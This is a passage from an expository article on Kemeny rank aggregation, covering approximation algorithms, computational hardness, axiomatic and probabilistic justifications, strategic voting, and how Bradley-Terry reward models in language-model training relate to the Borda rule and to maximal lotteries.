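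Let the three majorities in such a cycle have shares p, q and r of the voters. Each alternative in the cycle is equally likely to be the pivot, so the pair in the wrong order has an average cost of (p + q + r)/3 per voter. Any ranking must reverse at least one of the arrows, say the one with share p. Its cost on the three pairs is then at least p + (1 − q) + (1 − r), or a third of this for the pair in question, on average over the three pivots. No voter agrees with all three majorities, so p + q + r is at most 2. Since p is at least 1/2, it follows that

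**p + q + r ≤ 2 · (p + (1 − q) + (1 − r)).**

Pivot sorting therefore has an average cost of at most twice the minimum.

In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed that a fast method can find a ranking whose disagreement with the group's preferences is within any chosen percentage of the minimum. If that minimum is a sizeable share of all pairs, sampling can find a ranking that is close enough. If it is small, even a rough ranking shows approximately where each alternative belongs, so the method can split the list in two and continue with each part.

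The running time is m^(2^Õ(1/ε)), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If we ignore these, getting within 10 percent takes about m¹⁰²⁴ steps. This counts as polynomial time because the exponent doesn't depend on m, but Li and colleagues call the scheme "primarily of theoretical interest" and use Borda in their experiments.

After any of these methods, we can improve the ranking by swapping two neighbours whenever a majority prefers the opposite order. Each swap lowers the total. Dwork and colleagues call their version *local Kemenization* and show that it takes little time. The result satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion, even if the original ranking didn't.

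For the six-alternative profile AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF from the section on three voters, Borda's rule gives ABDCEF, with a total of 19, if we break ties by majority. Two of the three voters put C above D, so swapping C and D lowers the total to 18 and gives ABCDEF, a Kemeny ranking.

### When a ratio says almost nothing

If three voters split 2 to 1 on every pair, the margin identity becomes

**total distance = m(m − 1)/2 + number of reversed arrows.**

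There are only m(m − 1)/2 arrows, so every ranking is within a factor of 2 of the minimum, and a guarantee of 2 is trivial. We can guarantee a factor of 1.5 by using the preferences only to choose between alphabetical order and its reverse. Each arrow points the wrong way in exactly one of these orders, so at least one of them reverses at most half the arrows. Its total is at most 1.5 times m(m − 1)/2, and no ranking has a total below m(m − 1)/2.

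The same applies to larger groups that are closely divided. If no majority is above 55 percent, every ranking is within a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22, of the minimum.

When all margins are equal, a guarantee on the number of reversed arrows is more informative, because it leaves out the disagreements that no ranking can avoid. Pivot sorting reverses at most three times the minimum number of arrows on average. This follows from the argument above, because pivot sorting reverses one arrow when it separates two members of a cycle, and every ranking must reverse at least one of the cycle's three arrows. The alphabetical order has no such guarantee. If the majorities contain no cycle, the minimum is zero and pivot sorting achieves it, while the alphabetical order and its reverse may each go against half the majorities.

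### Seven search engines in 2001

Dwork and colleagues tested several methods on the first 100 results from each of seven search engines (AltaVista, AlltheWeb, Excite, Google, HotBot, Lycos and Northern Light). They report using 38 queries but list only 37. The engines' results overlapped little. On average, a query produced about 423 different pages, of which 284 appeared in only one engine's results and fewer than two appeared in all seven.

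This made the lists *partial*, and minimising the footrule for partial lists is itself NP-hard. Dwork and colleagues therefore used a scaled footrule, which divides each place by the length of the list and has no guaranteed approximation ratio. They also tried four methods based on random walks. In one of these, MC4, the walker at page P picks another page Q at random and moves there if a majority of the engines that list both put Q higher. The pages where the walker spends the most time come first.

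The table shows how often the merged ranking disagreed with an engine about two pages on that engine's list.

| Method | Disagreement | After local Kemenization |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| Random walk MC1 | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Random walk MC2 | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Random walk MC3 | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Scaled footrule | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| Random walk MC4 | 10.5% | 10.4% |

MC4 performed best in this experiment although it has no approximation guarantee, and Borda's rule did much worse. Part of the reason may be that Borda's rule needs a score for pages an engine doesn't list, and there is no good way to choose one. The experiment doesn't show how close MC4 came to the best possible ranking, because Dwork and colleagues didn't compute the minimum.

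In 2010, Betzler and colleagues sent 37 queries to Google, Lycos, MSN Live Search and Yahoo!. They kept only the pages that all four engines listed, so every list was complete, and dropped one query that had 18 such pages. The other 36 queries gave profiles with between 55 and 163 alternatives. Although the problem is NP-hard for four voters, they found Kemeny rankings within milliseconds for some profiles with more than 100 alternatives.

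### Rankings that must respect fixed comparisons

Phung and Hamel's 2026 paper is about rankings in which the order of some pairs is fixed in advance. In biology, for example, researchers may combine rankings from noisy laboratory tests and later learn that one step of a process always comes before another. The best ranking is then the one with the fewest disagreements among those that keep the fixed pairs in order.

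Their main method changes Copeland's rule so that a fixed comparison overrides the majority. Each alternative scores one point for every alternative it is fixed above, and one for every alternative it beats by majority where no comparison is fixed. The method then sorts the alternatives by score. They prove that the resulting ranking's total distance is at most four times that of the best ranking that respects the fixed comparisons.

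But the method's own ranking may violate them. Suppose every voter has the ranking abcd, and we require d to be above a. Then a scores 2 for beating b and c, while d scores only 1, for its fixed place above a, so the method puts a above d. Phung and Hamel acknowledge the problem and suggest first building a ranking that respects the fixed comparisons and otherwise stays close to the scores, then finding the best order within short, overlapping segments. The factor of 4 doesn't automatically apply to the repaired ranking.

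They present the methods as suitable for large problems, but their experiments use at most 50 alternatives and no fixed comparisons. The experiments test another method, which settles as many pairs as possible, divides the remaining alternatives into groups of at most 20 where it can, and solves each group exactly. The table shows how often this method found a Kemeny ranking for 100 random profiles of 50 alternatives with φ = 0.9, compared with an older method that doesn't settle pairs first.

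| Voters | Older method | After settling pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 65 |
| 5 | 19 | 21 |
| 10 | 24 | 82 |
| 15 | 48 | 85 |
| 20 | 66 | 98 |

### Checking a ranking that someone else computed

Suppose an organisation publishes a ranking and says it is a Kemeny ranking of the votes. Anyone with the votes can quickly calculate the ranking's total distance from them, but it is much harder to tell whether another ranking has a smaller total distance.

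*coNP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The question "is this a Kemeny ranking?" is in coNP, because a ranking with a smaller total proves that the answer is no. Olivier Hudry conjectured in 2013 that the question is *coNP-complete*, meaning that every problem in coNP reduces to it. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved this in 2021, and Madarasi showed that it holds even for three voters who split 2 to 1 on every pair.

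The 2021 proof starts from the problem of checking whether a given feedback arc set is as small as possible. If we can drop an arrow from the set and still break every cycle, the answer is no. Otherwise, we use McGarvey's recipe to turn the graph into a profile and choose a ranking that follows all arrows outside the set. This ranking reverses the arrows in the set and no others, so it is a Kemeny ranking exactly when no feedback arc set is smaller.

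Some Kemeny rankings probably have no short, easily checked evidence that they are optimal. If they all did, we could prove that no ranking has a total of d or less by presenting a Kemeny ranking whose total exceeds d, along with the evidence that it is optimal. This would put a coNP-complete problem in NP and make NP equal to coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

Finding out who comes first is harder still, as far as anyone knows. We saw in the section on four voters that deciding whether a given alternative is first in some Kemeny ranking is complete for Θ₂ᵖ. This is the class of problems that one batch of NP questions can settle. For an alternative a, the batch contains two questions for every possible total d:

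- Is there a ranking with a total distance of at most d?
- Is there such a ranking with a in first place?

The answers give the smallest total overall and the smallest total with a on top. a can come first exactly when the two are equal. For three voters and twenty alternatives, 1,142 questions are enough. Madarasi proved that deciding whether a can come first is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, even with three voters who split 2 to 1 on every pair. The same is true of deciding whether a is above b in some Kemeny ranking, or in every one.

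Even a correct answer from a solver may therefore not determine the winner. For the voters abc, bca and cab, a solver could return any of the three rankings, each with a different winner, without showing that the others are equally good. A publisher can check whether b could also come first by running the solver again with b fixed on top and comparing the totals. An approximation ratio doesn't determine the winner either, since rankings with nearly the same total can have different winners.

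### Proving that a particular answer is good

Although short proofs of optimality probably don't exist for every profile, they do exist for many. One kind consists of a list of majority cycles, each with a positive weight. For every arrow, the weights of the cycles that contain it must add up to at most its margin. Any ranking reverses at least one arrow in each cycle, so the margins it reverses add up to at least the sum of all the weights. By the margin identity,

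**smallest total distance ≥ (sum of the smaller sides) + (sum of the cycle weights).**

The best lower bound of this kind equals the bound from the integer program's relaxation, so a solver can find the weights, and a reader can check them using only addition.

In the six-alternative example, we can use the cycles D → A → B → D, E → B → C → E and F → C → D → F, which share no arrows. Every margin is 1, so each cycle can have weight 1. The smaller sides add up to 15 and the cycles add 3, so no ranking can have a total below 18. This proves that ABCDEF is a Kemeny ranking and that the Borda ranking ABDCEF, with a total of 19, is at most 1 above the minimum.

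Commercial solvers round their intermediate results, so the weights are worth checking in exact arithmetic. Phung and Hamel (2025) warn that on difficult inputs, rounding can lead a solver to a ranking slightly worse than the best one.

If the lower bound and the total differ, a publisher can report both. For example, a total of 1,040 and a lower bound of 1,000 prove that the ranking's total is within 4 percent of the minimum. If every ranking with a different winner has a total of at least 1,041, the published winner comes first in every optimal ranking, even though the rest of the published ranking may not be optimal.

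## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Even when a solver can find a Kemeny ranking and prove that it is one, a group still has to decide whether it wants that ranking. The decision depends partly on why its members disagree. Search engines may rank the same pages differently because they make different mistakes, while people who agree on all the facts may rank public projects differently because they want different things.

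### The axioms behind Kemeny's rule

In 1978, Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies three conditions, if we count all tied rankings as winners. *Neutrality* means that the names of the alternatives make no difference. *Reinforcement* means that if two groups vote separately and some rankings win in both, exactly those rankings must win when the groups merge. The last condition is a version of Condorcet's majority principle. If a majority prefers a to b, no winning ranking may put b directly above a. If a and b tie and are adjacent in a winning ranking, swapping them must give another winning ranking.

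Kemeny's rule satisfies all three conditions. Total distances add up when groups merge, so a ranking that is best in both groups is also best in the merged group, and it beats any ranking that is not best in both. The majority condition holds because, as we saw, swapping two neighbours to follow a majority lowers the total. Proving that no other rule satisfies all three conditions is the difficult part of the theorem.

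The Borda rule satisfies the first two but not the third. Suppose three voters have the ranking abc and two have bca. The Borda scores are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c, so the Borda ranking is bac. This puts b directly above a, although three of the five voters prefer a to b. Kemeny's rule gives abc, which has a total distance of 4, compared with 5 for bac.

When people have different values, the majority condition is the controversial one. Anyone who doubts that 51 percent should always prevail over 49 percent has no reason to accept it, so the theorem gives them no reason to use Kemeny's rule.

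### One true order or several

Young gave another argument in 1988. Suppose there is one true order, and each voter's ranking is an independent draw from a Mallows model centred on it, with the same φ for everyone. If a proposed order has a total distance of D to the n voters' rankings, the probability of drawing those rankings is

**φᴰ / Zⁿ.**

Z is the same for every proposed order, so the most likely true order is the one with the smallest D, which is a Kemeny ranking.

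A mixture of groups violates the first assumption, because each group has its own central ranking. For example, if six voters have the ranking abcde and four have edcba, the formula still gives abcde as the most likely true order, but the model fits the votes badly. Even with the best value of φ, about 0.78, a voter has only a 2.7 percent chance of having one of these two rankings, and the chance that all ten do is less than one in a thousand trillion. A model with two opposing groups fits the votes far better, but it has no single true order to estimate.

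Lu and Boutilier (2010), in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, also find the likelihood argument hard to reconcile with voters who have "genuinely distinct preferences". They argue that the choice of rule should depend on what the ranking is for. On the voting site in Li and colleagues' study, the purpose is to have users drag alternatives as little as possible, and a Kemeny ranking can achieve that whether users disagree because of mistakes or because their preferences differ.

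### A ranking as a hiring plan

Lu and Boutilier propose a different purpose for the ranking. A hiring committee ranks the candidates before it knows who will accept the job, then hires the highest-ranked candidate who is available. Each candidate is unavailable with probability p, independently of the others. A committee member is dissatisfied if the person hired isn't her favourite among those available, and the best ranking minimizes the expected number of dissatisfied members.

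If p is close to 1, usually at most one candidate is available and the ranking makes no difference. When it does make a difference, there are most likely exactly two candidates left. For any given pair, this has probability (1 − p)² · p^(m−2), and the dissatisfied members are those who disagree with the ranking about that pair. The expected number of dissatisfied members is therefore approximately

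**(1 − p)² · p^(m−2) · (total Kendall tau distance),**

plus much smaller terms for three or more available candidates. Lu and Boutilier prove that, when p is close enough to 1, every best ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

For five candidates and ten committee members, the condition requires p to be above 99.75 percent. When p is 99.75 percent, two or more candidates are available in only about one in 16,000 searches, so the committee would almost never need its ranking. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Kemeny rankings may also do well for smaller p.

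Kemeny rankings can do badly when most candidates are available. Suppose ten members have the ranking cbad, ten have dbac and nineteen have abcd. The only Kemeny ranking is bacd, which puts b first because b beats every other candidate by majority. But b is nobody's favourite, so if all four candidates are available, hiring b leaves all 39 members dissatisfied, while hiring a leaves only 20. Since b is everyone's second choice, whether this counts against Kemeny's rule depends on whether second choices should matter.

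### When 40 percent want the opposite

Suppose 60 percent of voters hold one ranking and 40 percent hold its reverse. Let D be the largest possible distance. Any ranking agrees with exactly one of the two groups on each pair, so if it is at distance xD from the majority's ranking, it is at distance (1 − x)D from the minority's. The average distance is

(0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)) · D = (0.4 + 0.2x) · D,

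which is smallest when x is 0. Kemeny's rule therefore returns the majority's ranking unchanged, and it would do the same if the majority were only 51 percent.

In his 1959 article, Kemeny also proposed a rule that minimises the average *squared* distance. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that researchers dismissed it too quickly. In this example, the squared rule behaves like a mean, whereas Kemeny's rule behaves like a median. The squared rule minimises 0.6x² + 0.4(1 − x)², which is smallest at x = 0.4, so its result is at distance 0.4D from the majority's ranking and 0.6D from the minority's, up to rounding.

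Lederer and colleagues prove that when a group is split between two rankings, the Squared Kemeny rule divides the pairs they disagree on in proportion to the rankings' weights. They also prove a counterpart to Young and Levenglick's theorem. Squared Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, this proportionality condition and *continuity*, which requires that a large enough group can outweigh any other. Choosing between Kemeny and Squared Kemeny is therefore largely a choice between majority rule and proportionality.

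To compare Kemeny and Squared Kemeny in practice, Lederer and colleagues combined three rankings of 25 cities, with a weight of 40 percent for income per person and 30 percent each for air quality and sunshine. The Kemeny ranking starts with the same seven cities as the income ranking, in the same order. Dubai, which is first for sunshine and eleventh for income, comes eleventh under Kemeny and fifth under Squared Kemeny.

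Dividing pairs in proportion doesn't necessarily divide what people care about in proportion. If 60 percent have the ranking abcde and 40 percent have edcba, all twenty rankings at distance 4 from abcde are Squared Kemeny rankings. One is eabcd, which puts the majority's last choice first, and another is baedc, which puts the majority's second choice first. These tie under the rule, although each group may prefer one to the other.

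The guarantees are also weaker with more than two rankings. On long lists, the average distance from the result to any group with 40 percent of the weight is at most about 0.79D. With six alternatives, the rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking that about 17 percent of voters hold.

The Squared Kemeny rule is also NP-hard. Lederer and colleagues proved this for four equally weighted rankings, and the 2026 result for three voters lets us reduce the number to three. The proof uses the same profile, with three copies of the alternatives, as the proof that Egalitarian Kemeny is hard for three voters.

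In that profile, the distances to any ranking add up to at least 3K, where K is the smallest total distance for the original three voters, and some ranking is at distance exactly K from each voter. That ranking therefore has the smallest sum of squared distances, 3K². A fast method for Squared Kemeny with three voters would let us compute K. With two equally weighted rankings, the problem is easy, because any ranking halfway between them is best.

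An approximate solution may lose the proportionality that makes the rule attractive. A Kemeny ranking's average squared distance is at most twice the minimum. For example, when 60 percent of the group holds one ranking and 40 percent holds another at distance D from it, the Kemeny ranking's average is 0.4D², compared with a minimum of 0.24D², but the minority gets none of the disputed pairs. Lederer and colleagues found that a commercial solver could compute exact solutions reasonably fast for up to 80 alternatives and three to five rankings.

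### Voters who misreport

So far, we have assumed that voters report their true preferences, but a voter can sometimes get a result closer to her preferences by misreporting them. Suppose two voters have the ranking dabc, two have abcd, two have cdab, and one has bcda. The only Kemeny ranking is dabc, which disagrees with the last voter's ranking on four pairs. If she reports cbda instead, the only Kemeny ranking is cdab, which disagrees with her true ranking on three pairs. The new ranking no longer places b above c, as she wants, but it does place c above both d and a, which she also wants.

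In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Eberl and Lederer (2026) ask whether any reasonable rule can prevent this. They assume that a voter prefers results at a smaller Kendall tau distance from her true ranking. They also assume that the rule returns a single ranking without using chance, treats all voters alike, and puts a above b whenever every voter does. They prove that no such rule is *strategyproof*, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting, in two cases:

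- There are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters.
- There are four alternatives and the number of voters is a multiple of four.

This theorem doesn't cover odd numbers of voters. With four alternatives and three or five voters, strategyproof rules with these properties exist. Eberl and Lederer also consider rules that, like Kemeny's, return the majority order whenever the majority preferences form a ranking. They prove that none of these rules is strategyproof with at least four alternatives and at least nine voters, except perhaps when there are 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters.

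The smallest cases of the first theorem came from a computer search. For five alternatives and two voters, Eberl and Lederer wrote the conditions as a logical formula with 59 million clauses, and a SAT solver showed in less than a minute that it cannot be satisfied. They then verified the whole theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle.

They also measure how much a voter can gain by lying, as the factor by which a lie can increase the number of pairs on which the result agrees with her true ranking. For ten alternatives, the largest possible factor is between 35 and 45 under Kemeny's rule and 44 or 45 under Squared Kemeny. Under Borda, it is infinite, because a lie can raise the number of pairs from zero. These are worst cases over any number of voters, so they don't show how often lying helps. But they are no reason to prefer either rival to Kemeny's rule. Unlike the other two, Kemeny's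 rule is also strategyproof for three alternatives if we break ties suitably.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. If we return the ranking of a random voter, nobody can gain by lying, because a voter's report matters only if we draw it, and then she gets exactly what she reported. When 60 percent of voters have one ranking and 40 percent have the opposite one, each group's average distance from the result is the same as under Squared Kemeny. But the result may be the minority's ranking in full.

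### Training language models on human comparisons

Developers of language models also combine the preferences of people who disagree. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people called annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns from these choices to give each answer a score, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

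The usual way to fit the scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which is the Plackett-Luce model for two alternatives. If answers y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the probability that an annotator prefers y is

**1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).**

The model has one score per answer for everyone, so it treats disagreement between annotators as noise around shared preferences.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what happens when the annotators really do disagree. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all pairs, and every answer can have any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins against a random opponent equals its actual share, because otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. The predicted share increases with the score, so the answers' scores are in the same order as their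 shares of wins. The share of wins is the Borda score on a different scale. **Fitting Bradley-Terry scores therefore ranks the answers by the Borda rule.**

In the example where three voters rank the options abc and two rank them bca, a wins 60 percent of its comparisons, b wins 70 percent and c wins 20 percent. Borda therefore puts b first, while Kemeny puts a first. The best-fitting scores are −0.31 for a, 0 for b and −1.55 for c. Under the fitted model, an annotator prefers a to b with probability 42 percent, but the true figure is 60 percent.

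Fitting these scores and computing the Borda ranking directly are both easy. The Borda ranking's total distance is also at most five times the minimum, but here Borda picks a different winner. That choice may be reasonable, since everyone ranks b first or second, while two of the five voters rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which critics see as a preference for blandness.

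The influence of c, which every voter ranks below b, is harder to defend. Without c, a wins with three votes out of five. With c, the result depends on how often c appears in the data. If a and b are equally common, a gets the highest score when c makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the data can change which answer wins.

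*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) tested this sensitivity on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Varying how often each option appears could change the Borda order for 20 percent of the questions and the top option for 9 percent. The test used scores estimated from different groups' answers, not real comparisons of chatbot responses.

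Real reward models also depart from the theorem's assumptions. They have to score answers they have never seen, so their scores cannot vary independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model restricted in this way can score an answer above one that every annotator prefers to it. Some developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fitted model then ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which would put *a* first here.

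### Choosing answers by lottery

One proposal is to replace the single best answer with a *maximal lottery*. This is a probability distribution over the answers that no other distribution beats on average when we draw one answer from each and compare the two by majority margin. If one answer beats all others, it gets probability 1. For the voters abc, bca and cab, each answer gets probability 1/3. Linear programming can find a maximal lottery quickly.

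In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population with the same preferences as our five voters, with blue as a, red as b and green as c. Standard training made the model answer red almost every time, while a method that approximates maximal lotteries made it answer blue. When the majorities formed a cycle, the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time, and standard training converged on green.

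These results match the theory, but choosing among three one-word answers is far simpler than a real conversation. Open-ended questions have too many possible answers to list in a linear program, so the method trains the model against its own earlier outputs. Maximal lotteries also give a 40 percent minority no influence when the other 60 percent prefer one answer to every other, because that answer gets probability 1.

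### Estimating the average user's reward

Shirali and colleagues want to maximise the average reward across different types of users, which accounts for how strongly people feel. They prove that anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to do this.

For example, suppose annotators choose a over b 60 percent of the time. Everyone might like a more than b by 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Alternatively, 80 percent of annotators might like a more by 1.10, and so choose it three quarters of the time, while the other 20 percent like b more by 10 and almost never choose a. Both cases produce the same 60 percent, but annotators like a more on average in the first case and b more on average in the second.

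Knowing which comparisons come from the same person allows a partial correction. If every type of user compares every pair, the average can be learned exactly. This is because the odds that all types choose a rather than all choosing b are the product of their individual odds, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their differences in reward.

The method uses only comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no method that trains the language model directly in this way can learn the average correctly and also use the comparisons on which types disagree. If each type is equally likely to choose either answer, three types all agree on a quarter of comparisons, and ten types on only one in 512.

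They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for the reward model, and from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for the directly trained language model. However, they drew new choices for each pair of answers until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the choices they discarded.

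Another option is to train a reward model for each type and average the models' scores. This uses all the data, but someone has to identify the types, then train and store a model for each.

Maximising the average reward is also a debatable goal. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one user gives a long summary a reward of 4 and a short one 0, a second does the reverse, and a third gives both 0. All three give a medium-length summary 1. The medium-length summary wins under Borda, an outcome Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". The long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but each is worth nothing to two of the three users.

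### Serving groups separately

If each user can have her own answer, the groups may not need to compromise. The table compares the options when 60 percent hold one ranking and 40 percent hold its reverse. Distances are fractions of the maximum.

| Method | Distance for the 60% | Distance for the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Squared Kemeny | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Random voter's ranking (expected) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
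| One ranking per group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes we know which group each user belongs to. A voting site might find out by asking one question, as in the section on mixtures. For language models, Shirali and colleagues mention EM-DPO, which estimates the types and trains a model for each at the same time, but they consider it complicated and note that it has no guarantees. They also argue for one shared model when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than personal taste. Separate rankings also don't help a committee that has to hire one person.

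### Where the hardness doesn't matter

The hardness of Kemeny's problem doesn't affect language-model training if annotators compare only a few answers to each prompt. With eight answers, the exact method that fills in a table over subsets needs only 256 entries, so a developer could compute a Kemeny ranking for every prompt. The Bradley-Terry model became standard for other reasons, such as that it can be fitted to scattered comparisons.

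The hardness often doesn't matter when the group needs only a top choice. If one alternative beats each of the others by majority, it comes first in every Kemeny ranking and can be found by counting votes. If none does, finding a Kemeny winner is still hard in general, but the group can use the Borda winner or a maximal lottery instead. A hiring committee could also wait until it knows who is available, vote again, and hire the candidate with the most first-choice votes. Under Lu and Boutilier's measure of dissatisfaction, this is always at least as good as following a ranking made in advance.

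NP-hardness matters when a group needs a single ranking of many items and wants it to come as close as possible to following majorities or to dividing the disputed pairs in proportion.
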